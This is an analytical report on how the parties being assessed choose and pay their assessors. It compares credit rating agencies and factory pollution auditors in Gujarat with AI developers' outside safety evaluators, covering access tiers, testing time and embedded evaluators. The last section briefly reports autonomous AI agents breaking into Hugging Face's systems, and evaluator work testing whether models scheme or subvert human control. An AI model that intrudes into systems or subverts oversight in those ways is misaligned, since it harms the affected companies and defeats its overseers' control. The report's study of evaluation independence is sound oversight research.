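The argument does not require anyone to be fooled, unlike models in which trusting investors take inflated ratings at face value. Partnoy's best evidence comes from Thomas McGuire, an executive vice president at Moody's, who complained to the SEC in 1995 that regulation was harming the rating business. McGuire described insurers who bought junk bonds with generous ratings to avoid the capital charge. The issuer sold its debt, the banker and the agency collected their fees, and the insurer knew what it had bought. McGuire said an agency could not lose credibility this way because "there is no one to be misled".

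In a milder version of this argument, *Limits of Dodd-Frank's Rating Agency Reform* (2013) suggests that agencies with a guaranteed market had no reason to be more than minimally competent, and never became very good at financial analysis or detecting fraud. This fits Raiter's account of S&P, in which managers would not pay for a better model when the company already had more than 90 percent of the market.

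One reply is that ratings did inform people. W. Braddock Hickman, who studied corporate bonds from 1900 to 1943, found that about 10 percent of the bonds Moody's rated Aaa defaulted, compared with more than 40 percent of those rated Ba, just below investment grade. Partnoy answers that an agency can keep a respectable record by following the market and correcting its grades after bad news is out. Coffee, who thinks the license explains the lack of competition but not the inflated ratings, points to evidence that ratings strongly influence what borrowers pay. That evidence doesn't settle whether ratings were informative, because a rating that carried no information would also lower the borrower's interest rate if it let the bondholder set aside less capital.

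Coffee makes a better argument with corporate bonds. The same agencies rated them under the same rules, but those ratings did not fail in the same way. If the license alone corrupted ratings, it should have corrupted these too. Coffee attributes the difference to bargaining power. No single client brought an agency more than 1 percent of its corporate bond business, whereas in 2007 six underwriters handled over half of all mortgage securities and could take their deals to another agency. The two explanations are more compatible than their supporters tend to admit. The license made the grade valuable whether or not it was accurate, and the concentrated market gave a few banks the power to demand it.

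### Measuring the license

Testing the argument requires a case in which a rating's legal force changed while its information stayed the same. Kisgen and Strahan (2010) studied such a case in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS), a Canadian agency, had been rating companies for years when the SEC's staff recognized it as the fourth NRSRO in February 2003. Its ratings did not change that day, but investors could now use them to satisfy the rules.

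Bond yields then moved toward what the DBRS ratings implied. A DBRS rating one notch above a company's other ratings was associated with a fall of 0.39 percentage points in the company's borrowing cost. On a $100 million bond that is $390,000 a year, compared with the one-off fee of $20,000 to $30,000 that agencies typically charged in the 1990s. The effect came mainly from companies that DBRS rated higher than its rivals did, which is consistent with investors using the ratings to satisfy rules, since those investors care about the higher rating. If recognition had instead persuaded investors that DBRS was a better agency than they had thought, its low ratings should have raised yields about as much as its high ratings lowered them.

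The study shows that legal permission had a price, but not that the price made agencies careless, which is the second half of Partnoy's claim. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (2013), by Christian Opp, Marcus Opp and Milton Harris, models how that could happen. In the model, investors are rational and the agency has to spend money to find out how good a bond is. Without regulation, the agency can charge for a high grade only if investors believe it has done this work. A small regulatory advantage for high grades can make ratings more or less informative. Past a certain size, the advantage makes it more profitable for the agency to skip the work and give out high grades, which let issuers and investors share the regulatory savings.

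In the earlier example of when an agency lies, inflating a grade cost the agency $1.8 million on average, so it turned down a $1 million fee. If half of its future income came from customers who need a rating by law and would stay after a scandal, the reputation it risks would be worth half as much. The expected cost of lying would fall to $900,000, and the agency would take the fee. It would also lie if the rating's legal value pushed the fee above $1.8 million, even if its reputation were worth as much as before.

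Behr, Kisgen and Taillard looked for this by comparing ratings that Moody's assigned before and after the 1975 rule. Companies given the same rating did worse if they received it after the rule. Those rated Baa, Moody's equivalent of BBB, were 19 percent more likely to be downgraded to junk later. The difference is hard to attribute to the rule alone, because Moody's had begun charging corporate issuers in 1970, so the companies rated after the rule had paid for their ratings. The economy of the late 1970s was also harder on borrowers.

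Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace avoided some of these problems by studying commercial mortgage securities, which are bonds repaid from loans on offices, shops and apartment blocks. In *CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and the Crisis of 2007–2009* (2010), they found that the quality of the loans had not changed much over the boom and that defaults in the crisis were not unusual by historical standards, so the usual excuses do not apply. But the agencies had let the cushion beneath the AAA tranches shrink until it was too thin. A later version of the paper uses the 2001 bank rule as a test. After the rule cut the capital that banks needed for AAA and AA commercial mortgage bonds, yields on those bonds fell relative to corporate bonds with the same grades, but yields on lower-rated commercial mortgage bonds did not.

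The yields are good evidence that banks valued the lower capital charge. The evidence that this led to the thinner cushions is weaker. The agencies may have become less cautious because few commercial loans had defaulted in the preceding good years. Competition also seems to have contributed, judging by Clarkson's 2003 review of market share at Moody's, and the new capital rule would have made each of those deals more worth winning.

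### What became of the rules

In 2003 the SEC asked the public whether it should drop the NRSRO category. It listed possible substitutes, such as letting broker-dealers use their own ratings or setting haircuts by a bond's market yield, which resembles Partnoy's proposal. The SEC adopted none of them. After the crisis White, like Partnoy, urged the Senate to end the legal force of ratings altogether.

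Congress largely agreed. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010, gave every federal agency a year to review its regulations, remove any reliance on credit ratings and substitute another standard of creditworthiness. The bank regulators did not finish their main replacement until 2013, and the SEC did not take ratings out of its money-fund rule until 2015. Coffee had foreseen the difficulty, because funds that compete on returns are tempted to take too much risk, and a regulator who removes ratings has to find some other way to stop them.

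For securitizations, the bank regulators chose a formula that starts from the capital the underlying loans would need and adjusts for the size of the cushion and the number of loans already in trouble. For an ordinary senior tranche with a 20 percent cushion over healthy mortgages, the result is below the minimum weight of 20 percent, so the minimum applies and the bank needs $1.6 million per $100 million, the same as for an AAA bond in 2002. For the AAA slice of the CDO in the earlier example, the formula gives about $33 million, compared with $1.6 million under the old table. Most of the difference comes from accounting for how thin the tranches inside the CDO are, which regulators could have done in 2001 without relying on ratings.

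Even so, ratings have kept much of their power. Bradshaw (2021) argues in *Credit Rating Agencies* that regulation still relies substantially on ratings and that the agencies still hold a quasi-governmental position. Many private investment mandates also refer to ratings, and Section 939A does not cover those mandates.

Insurance is the largest gap, because the section binds only federal agencies and the states regulate insurers. For mortgage securities, state insurance regulators did replace ratings with outside firms' estimates of expected losses, as *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations* (Hanley and Nikolova, 2013) describes. The NAIC chose those firms, so neither the issuer nor the insurer could shop for a better estimate. For most other bonds, insurers' capital charges still depend on the rating agencies' grades.

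Some of those grades are now private, meaning the agency shows the rating to the issuer and the investors in the deal but does not publish it. Insurers hold many bonds with private ratings because they lend directly to companies and investment funds instead of buying on the public market. The NAIC counted more than 8,000 privately rated securities in insurers' portfolios in 2023, nearly three times as many as in 2019. When NAIC staff compared about a hundred of these ratings with their own assessments, the private ratings averaged two to three notches higher. The sample was small, and the staff may be stricter than the agencies. But private ratings lack the protection that bank regulators cited in 2001, because the wider market never sees them and the insurers that do see them benefit from generous ones. Under a procedure that took effect in 2026, NAIC staff can challenge a rating they consider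 at least three notches too high.

A law can give outside assessments legal effect without a closed list of approved assessors, and AI statutes that rely on such assessments involve the same choice. Underwriters Laboratories, which insurance companies founded in 1901 to test appliances, had earned consumers' trust by the 1920s without regulation behind its label. The federal workplace safety agency later named it as one of two approved testers for certain equipment, which one critic called a monopoly. In 1988 the agency replaced the two names with published criteria that any laboratory could try to meet, and by July 1993 ten laboratories had qualified. When the SEC recognized DBRS ten years later, it still used criteria developed by its own staff, and DBRS was only the fourth agency on its list.

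## Experiments and before-and-after studies of who pays the assessor

Issuers paid every large rating agency during the mortgage boom, so economists have had to look elsewhere for cases in which the way assessors were hired or paid changed and little else did. The cleanest case involves factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to send the state regulator a yearly audit. The factory picks and pays the audit firm, which is supposed to visit three times a year, sample the waste water and the boiler chimney, and report what it finds. The court that created the scheme added safeguards against the conflict of interest. Auditors must renew their certificates every two years, a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that files false reports can lose its certificate.

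*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) showed how little these safeguards achieved. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Plants that hired their own auditors during the study paid 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

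With the regulator's help, the economists ran a two-year trial on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose 233 plants at random for a new system and left the other 240 to hire their own auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported.
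- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported that 7 percent of the plants exceeded the limit on dust from boiler chimneys. The colleges found that 59 percent did.

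| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants in the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just under the limit (75 to 100 percent of it), according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average under-reporting of all pollutants, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

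Fifteen audit firms worked under both arrangements in the second year, so the economists could compare each firm with itself. Over the whole trial, a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it. The difference between the two arrangements was therefore not simply a result of better firms joining the new system.

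Plants also polluted less under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, as was the rise of under 3 percentage points in the share of readings within the limits. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the average depends heavily on a few of them. Capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

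The way the regulator usually responded to violations explains this pattern, because honest audits changed what a plant did only when the plant expected somebody to act on them. When the regulator found a plant at more than ten times the limit, over 70 percent of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the power. For plants slightly over the limit, under 10 percent were.

In any one year, between a quarter and just over a third of the plants in each group filed no audit. The trial also lasted only two years, which may be too short for auditors and colleges to learn to collude. Its main weakness as a guide to reform is that it tested four changes together, because there were too few plants to test each one separately.

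The economists estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old one. An auditor who started doing honest work would therefore have lost 5,000 rupees on average, and one who measured nothing would have gained 21,000. The higher fee cannot explain the improvement by itself, so auditors must have thought that false reports had become riskier.

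Some evidence also suggests that the re-checks and the accuracy bonus improved reporting. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell gradually during the first year as they cleaned up, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, while reports from the other plants stayed flat. When a college had recently re-measured one of an auditor's clients, the auditor reported more accurately at plants outside the new system, where nobody had told it to expect checks. Neither comparison was randomized, and the economists call the evidence on re-checks tentative.

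### When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers

Nobody has run a trial like this on credit ratings, but a comparison from the 1970s comes close. From 1970, when Moody's began charging corporate issuers, until July 1974, when S&P did the same, the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment models.

Jiang and colleagues compared S&P's and Moody's grades on corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. S&P's grades were lower than Moody's while investors still paid S&P, but rose to match them after S&P began charging issuers. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.10 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year. S&P raised its grades only on bonds with larger expected fees or weaker borrowers, where Jiang and colleagues thought S&P or the issuer had more reason to want a higher grade.

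Using Moody's as the benchmark makes this a strong design because anything that affected both agencies equally, such as a recession or the SEC's 1975 rule giving their ratings legal force, should cancel out. But the comparison shows only that S&P's ratings moved to the level of Moody's, and S&P might have been too harsh before.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switch, along with the earlier one at Moody's, and interprets the higher grades as a sign of better information. Companies that an issuer-paid agency rated more optimistically tended to be more profitable later. After the switches, issuer-paid agencies also improved relative to investor-paid ones in the accuracy and speed of their default predictions. The paper suggests this is because a contract with the issuer helps the agency get private information. This gives some support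 to Bush's claim that issuer payment improved what the agencies knew.

The two studies are compatible, because an issuer that pays for a rating has good reason to share favorable private information but little reason to share bad news, so its rating could become both better informed and higher. The link to fees looks more like favoritism, although a larger fee might also have paid for more analysis.

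Either way, the effect of a fifth of a category was small compared with the gap Griffin and Tang found in the boom, when the average AAA slice of a CDO had only enough protection for a BBB, three categories lower. If payment by issuers caused that gap, it must have had a much larger effect on structured products than on ordinary bonds. One reason could be the amount of money involved. Research summarized in the Review of Finance found that agencies were most generous to whichever type of bond earned them the most revenue at the time. In 2005 structured products brought in 2.5 times as much as corporate bonds, but by 2009 corporate bonds brought in more.

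### Agencies that investors pay

A few agencies still charge investors, so economists can compare their ratings with those of the large issuer-paid firms. In *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, which subscribers pay. Moody's changed its ratings less often but was slower to identify companies heading for default. It was still slower after the economists allowed for its preference for stable ratings, which agencies often defend as what their users want. Rapid Ratings was also better at ranking companies by risk.

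That result is evidence against the Progressive Policy Institute's conclusion that issuer payment gives the market a stronger and less biased signal. But a later study with more agencies found neither payment model clearly better. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared the corporate bond ratings of three issuer-paid agencies with those of Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. If payment were the main influence on quality, S&P and Fitch should both have done better than Egan-Jones or both done worse.

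The payment models did differ in how ratings changed. Egan-Jones, which investors pay, updated its ratings more often than the issuer-paid agencies and was less likely to cut one by several steps at once, but it also reversed itself more often. The bond market reacted more strongly to rating changes by issuer-paid agencies than to those by Egan-Jones.

Both studies use a single investor-paid agency, so they cannot separate the effect of the payment model from the effect of that agency's methods. Rapid Ratings may be good at ranking companies because of its rating method rather than because investors pay it.

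Investors who pay for ratings can also have a stake in them. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones in January 2013 for misstatements in its application to become an NRSRO, including a claim that it did not know its clients' investment positions. An agency that knows those positions has a reason to keep a bond's rating high if a client holds it, and to cut the rating if a client is betting against it.

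*Investor-Paid Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2020) reports an experiment in which investor-paid ratings leaned toward the clients' positions, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors who were likely to scrutinize the ratings. This resembles the earlier theory in which trusting buyers make it profitable to inflate a grade, except that here the pressure comes from the buyers' side.

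Real ratings show some evidence of the same bias. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. An upgrade suits investors who want the extra interest without the extra capital charge, like the insurers McGuire of Moody's described in the 1990s. Charging investors would therefore leave the problem in place as long as the rules still reward high grades. But an investor-paid agency might also upgrade high-yielding bonds because it thinks the market has overestimated their risk, and the upgrades alone cannot rule that out.

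The best argument for having some investor-paid agencies may be their effect on other agencies and on the companies being rated. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, began covering it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk, and its rating changes carried more information. Li (2025), in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure*, found that managers also voluntarily disclosed more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their companies.

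Egan-Jones presumably did not choose companies at random. If its clients asked about companies whose finances were changing, S&P might have watched those companies more closely anyway. Still, the likely mechanism makes sense, because Egan-Jones could make S&P look slow by publishing a lower grade first, even though it could not take an issuer's business away from S&P.

### What happened when Fitch grew

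Before the crisis, politicians and regulators often called for more competition among agencies. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested the effect of competition using the growth of Fitch, which new managers refinanced in 1989 and then expanded through mergers. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied widely by industry. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 percent in air, water, truck and pipeline transport. They could therefore check whether the older agencies behaved differently in industries where Fitch had grown most.

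As Fitch's market share rose, S&P and Moody's gave higher grades, and their grades became less closely related to bond yields. S&P's grades also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the calculation, where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

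Rating shopping cannot explain the higher grades, since Moody's and S&P rated corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid. By the test described earlier, they point to looser standards.

Becker and Milbourn found that accounting ratios predicted default just as well in industries where Fitch was strong, which is evidence against the possibility that Fitch grew fastest where defaults were hard to predict. Fitch's growth was also unrelated to how much companies were borrowing or earning. Because Fitch tended to grow fastest where it had started small, they also predicted its later share of each industry from its 1995 share alone. Events in the 2000s could not have influenced that prediction.

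Their explanation is that an agency protects its reputation because it expects a good one to bring in profits later. A strong rival shrinks those profits, so the agency has less to lose by inflating a grade for a current customer. In the earlier example, halving what an agency stood to lose was enough to make it inflate a grade for a $1 million fee, and a strong competitor could cause a drop of that size. The problem is worse for corporate bonds because many mature ten or twenty years after their first rating, so mistakes take a long time to show.

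Competition does not always lower quality. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips found that insurance company ratings became more informative when S&P began competing with A.M. Best, the established specialist. Competition also appears to improve stock analysts' forecasts. Becker and Milbourn note that investors pay those analysts indirectly and soon learn whether a forecast was right. Together with Xia's result, this suggests that competition helps when assessors compete for the trust of people who use their assessments, and hurts when they compete for business from those they assess. The insurance case doesn't fit that rule neatly, and the rule rests on only a handful of markets.

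Becker and Milbourn also limit their claim to corporate bonds. Fitch was already well established in structured products before the boom, so their study cannot show how much competition contributed to the crisis.

### What reformers tried after the crisis

The earliest reform, a 2008 agreement between the agencies and Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, required issuers to pay upfront. Bolton and colleagues considered upfront payment a weaker remedy than compulsory publication, because the issuer can still hide a rating it dislikes.

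Senators Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, proposed an amendment to the Dodd-Frank Act that would have created a board under the SEC to pick the agency that gave each new structured product its first rating. The Progressive Policy Institute says the board would have chosen at random, with no involvement from the issuer. According to *Credit Rating Agency Review Board* (Dyess, 2015), the amendment passed the Senate by a wide majority, but Congress removed it from the bill after the rating industry protested.

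Congress put a weaker provision, Section 939F, in its place. It required the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system unless it "determines an alternative system would better serve the public interest", as quoted by the law firm Chapman and Cutler. It also required the SEC to write rules as it judged "necessary or appropriate", which left the agency considerable room to delay.

The SEC staff's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) drew on 32 comment letters, six of them from rating agencies, according to the legal news site JD Supra. It carries a notice that the Commission itself had expressed no view on it. The report weighed three options, which the law firm Orrick lists as assigning agencies to deals, strengthening an existing rule on sharing deal data, and paying agencies in ways that reward accuracy. The staff did not choose among them. They wanted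 more research, as Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported, and recommended a public discussion.

That discussion took place on 14 May 2013. Two months later Franken and Wicker were still pressing the SEC to act. The SEC never set up the board, so nobody knows whether the plan would have worked.

Dyess supports the board as better than doing nothing but identifies several practical problems. Small agencies would need experience before they could rate complicated deals, and Dyess suggests a special fund to pay for it. The board would also have to force issuers to use the ratings it assigned, since an issuer might otherwise buy a second rating and ignore the first. Board members would have their own conflicts of interest.

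Random assignment removes an agency's reason to please issuers but gives it no reason to work hard, a problem that also arises in Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model of hidden effort. The Gujarat trial used re-checks and an accuracy bonus to provide that incentive. A board for credit ratings would have had to judge AAA grades on bonds that might take years to fail, and in a boom almost every agency would have looked accurate.

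The data-sharing rule, 17g-5, did take effect. When an issuer hires an agency to rate an asset-backed security, the other recognized agencies can see the same deal data on a password-protected website. They can publish a rating nobody paid for, which should make it harder for an issuer to pressure the agency it hired. According to DFIN (2023), a company that provides such websites, an unhired agency must rate at least a tenth of the securities it looks up if it uses the sites more than a few times a year.

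The rule's obvious economic problem is that an unhired agency has to pay analysts to study a complicated deal and earns nothing for it. In 2024 the SEC claimed only that the rule "facilitates the potential issuance of unsolicited ratings". Corporate bonds suggest what the rule could achieve at best, because Moody's and S&P already rated nearly all of them regardless of who paid. Issuers could not shop for ratings, yet both agencies still loosened their standards as Fitch grew.

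A 2013 European Union regulation requires rotation of the agencies that rate re-securitizations (deals built from the tranches of other deals). An agency generally may not rate new re-securitizations backed by the same originator's assets for more than four years, after which it must take a break. The European Commission had originally proposed rotation for a much wider range of ratings. Few banks issued re-securitizations after the crisis, so the rule has rarely applied and offers almost no evidence about rotation.

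The Gujarat trial is more informative, because auditors there already had to leave a plant after three years. At plants that still chose their next auditor, 29 percent of readings were falsely reported as within the limit. An auditor who must leave one client still benefits from a reputation for leniency among the others.

The reforms also left the industry's structure much as it was. In March 2024 the United States had ten recognized agencies, but S&P, Moody's and Fitch still earned 91 percent of the revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service.

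### Which change has the best evidence

The evidence most directly supports re-checking assessors' work when they have something at stake. Auditors in Gujarat became more accurate when their pay began to depend on the colleges' measurements, and apparently also when they merely learned that a college had visited a client. Xia's result seems to be a looser version of re-checking, since Egan-Jones gave investors a second opinion to compare with S&P's.

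The next measure is to stop clients from choosing their own assessors, which probably needs to be combined with re-checks. Duflo and colleagues argue that re-checks alone would be a weak incentive if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known to be lenient would keep getting work. The bond data also suggest that the client's choice puts pressure on assessors. Large issuers, which could take the most business elsewhere, got better grades, and the department that monitored old CDOs was stricter than the one that competed for new ones. But no study has tested independent assignment by itself.

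The case for changing who pays is weaker. S&P's grades rose only slightly when it began charging issuers, and may have become better informed. Investor-paid agencies have done better than issuer-paid ones in one comparison and about the same in another, and they have biases of their own. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, argues that removing the incentive to inflate a rating does not create an incentive to get it right. The paper cites S&P's subprime ratings between 2007 and 2009, when there were no new deals to win. Lucas may overstate the case, because an agency defending its old grades against lawsuits still has reasons to avoid admitting mistakes. More competition has the worst record when the competing agencies depend on the same clients for income.

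Re-checking works only if the truth can be measured soon enough to matter. The colleges could return to a factory within days. Nobody in 2005 could have checked a forecast of house prices in 2008, but an outside inspector could have pulled a random sample of loan files and checked whether the borrowers lived in the houses and had no second mortgage. Nearly half the loans in private mortgage securities had a defect of this kind or an inflated appraisal, so even a small sample would have found many.

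## Contracts and surveys: how AI developers choose, pay and limit outside evaluators

AI developers mostly bring in outside evaluators voluntarily and settle the terms in private. OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts in November 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has surveyed developers for an index that grades their safety practices. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated with evaluators who would work inside their offices, and the press reported some of the bargaining. Nearly all of this information comes from the developers or from evaluators who had agreements with them.

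### Choice

Developers choose their own evaluators, and several now use many. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine for OpenAI's GPT-5. Two are government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Another is a team from Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI.

Disclosure has improved since then. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, but in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, Meta named eight organizations, including the accounting firm Deloitte and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. Google DeepMind had not named the evaluators of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, but it named three for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Elon Musk's xAI said in 2025 that outsiders had tested its Grok-4 model but did not name them, and it did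 not answer the 2026 survey.

A bank that disliked a preliminary rating could drop the agency, but investors could see which of the three major agencies was missing. A dropped AI evaluator is harder to notice. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) includes relationships with AI labs among the facts that METR sorts into six levels of secrecy. A developer could therefore shop for a lenient evaluator without leaving much trace. It would probably gain less from doing so than a bank did, because evaluators mostly specialize in different dangers and do not award a common grade.

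Anthropic compared its newest arrangement, under which METR staff work inside the company, to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison fits where the evaluators work better than how they are chosen. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot turn them away. Experts who spoke to Reuters in October were worried about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI decide who reviews them.

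### Payment

In mid-2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had paid private consultants "in some instances". By November it was offering to pay every assessor. Google DeepMind also pays its evaluators for their time, and both companies say payment does not depend on what the evaluators conclude.

In the 2026 survey, OpenAI described only METR, CAISI and the UK institute as having no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependency on it. It said only that Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, a firm that tests hacking abilities, had no governance ties to it. This suggests that OpenAI pays those three, and OpenAI did not claim that they could easily do without the money.

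A fee that doesn't depend on the result removes the incentive at the center of Bolton and colleagues' model, in which an agency earns nothing unless it reports good news. But evaluators can still hope to be hired again. S&P's staff worried about losing UBS's next deal, a concern that did not depend on getting a bonus for each AAA rating.

METR avoids this problem by refusing payment. It says on its website that it "does not accept compensation" for its risk assessments, and says in its funding statement that it has never accepted money from AI companies. It also bars donations by or at the direction of employees of the leading developers. Foundations and individuals supply most of its money, and a small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months, which suggests that an evaluator can grow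 without fees if donors care enough about its subject.

METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which it calls significant. OpenAI says such credits are not a financial incentive because evaluators use them principally for the evaluations. That is reasonable for the tests themselves, since evaluators need access to a model to test it. But METR also uses free credits for its general research and engineering, where they save it money.

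Access may matter more than the credits, because a donor can replace a fee but only the developer can provide its unreleased model. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access, whether or not anyone says so.

OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, for more than $5 billion before making it one of its outside assessors, according to a report in The Information cited by Zvi Mowshowitz in his newsletter, thezvi. Goodfire turned the offer down. It evidently does not badly need OpenAI's approval, but its owners may still want to sell one day, and OpenAI would be an obvious buyer.

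### Scope and access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a developer can limit: access to the model, information about it and time. It divides model access into levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send questions and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, which might include log-probabilities, the scores from which a model picks each next word. White-box access is complete and includes the ability to retrain the model.

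Suppose a model gives the correct one-word answer to a dangerous question once in fifty tries. An evaluator at the lowest level who asks fifty times has a 36 percent chance of never seeing that answer (0.98^50). An evaluator who can read the log-probabilities sees the 2 percent probability after asking once. The difference grows when the developer caps the number of questions. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reported caps in the 2026 survey, although they set higher caps for evaluators than for ordinary customers.

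Charnock and colleagues combine the three factors into access levels. The lowest, AL1, is black-box access with minimal information, which they think might suit a minor update or a low-risk model. The highest, AL3, is white-box access with comprehensive information, which they recommend for models with sudden jumps in ability or when the decision to release depends on the results.

The survey answers fall near the bottom of this scale. The deepest access that OpenAI and Meta reported was to a helpful-only model, and the deepest that Google DeepMind reported was to a model with the safety filters relevant to each evaluator's subject turned off. Both are black-box access. None of the three chose either of the survey's two deeper options, which were retraining the model and reading its internal workings directly.

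Evaluators also had little time. No company in the 2026 survey reported giving an evaluator more than three weeks of continuous access. In the 2025 survey, Google DeepMind reported three to five weeks and xAI more than five. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with a few days can run tests it has already built, but it has little chance to investigate unexpected results.

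Developers also decide when testing happens and on which version. OpenAI reported that outside tests finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company. Such tests can still inform a public release, but they come too late to prevent harm from internal use. Google DeepMind acknowledged that the version of Gemini 3.1 Pro it released had very minor changes from the one that went through the last safety tests, and said its summary for that model had not mentioned them.

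Some evaluators review a developer's own safety report instead of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a review of an Anthropic report, lists the material METR received: five passages cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This kind of review is a good way to catch weak reasoning but a poorer way to discover a risk that the developer never wrote about.

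### Evaluators inside the building

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised evaluators "employee-like access". Public concern was high because OpenAI's autonomous agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

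Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluators, with METR in the top one. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations, and those in the second receive more information. SecureBio, in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access afterward. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, was supposed to be Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, working inside the company with access to internal systems. In October the two were still working out a partnership covering model evaluations, attempts to break the safeguards, and tests of whether models behave as intended.

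OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, promised "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and saved copies of models from partway through training. Each assessor has its own assignment:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
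- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good outputs. It sets its own priorities within that run. A second project, on OpenAI's monitoring systems, awaits agreement on its scope.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI runs on its models. Both sides intend a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access.
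- Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs by examining the inside of models. The main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

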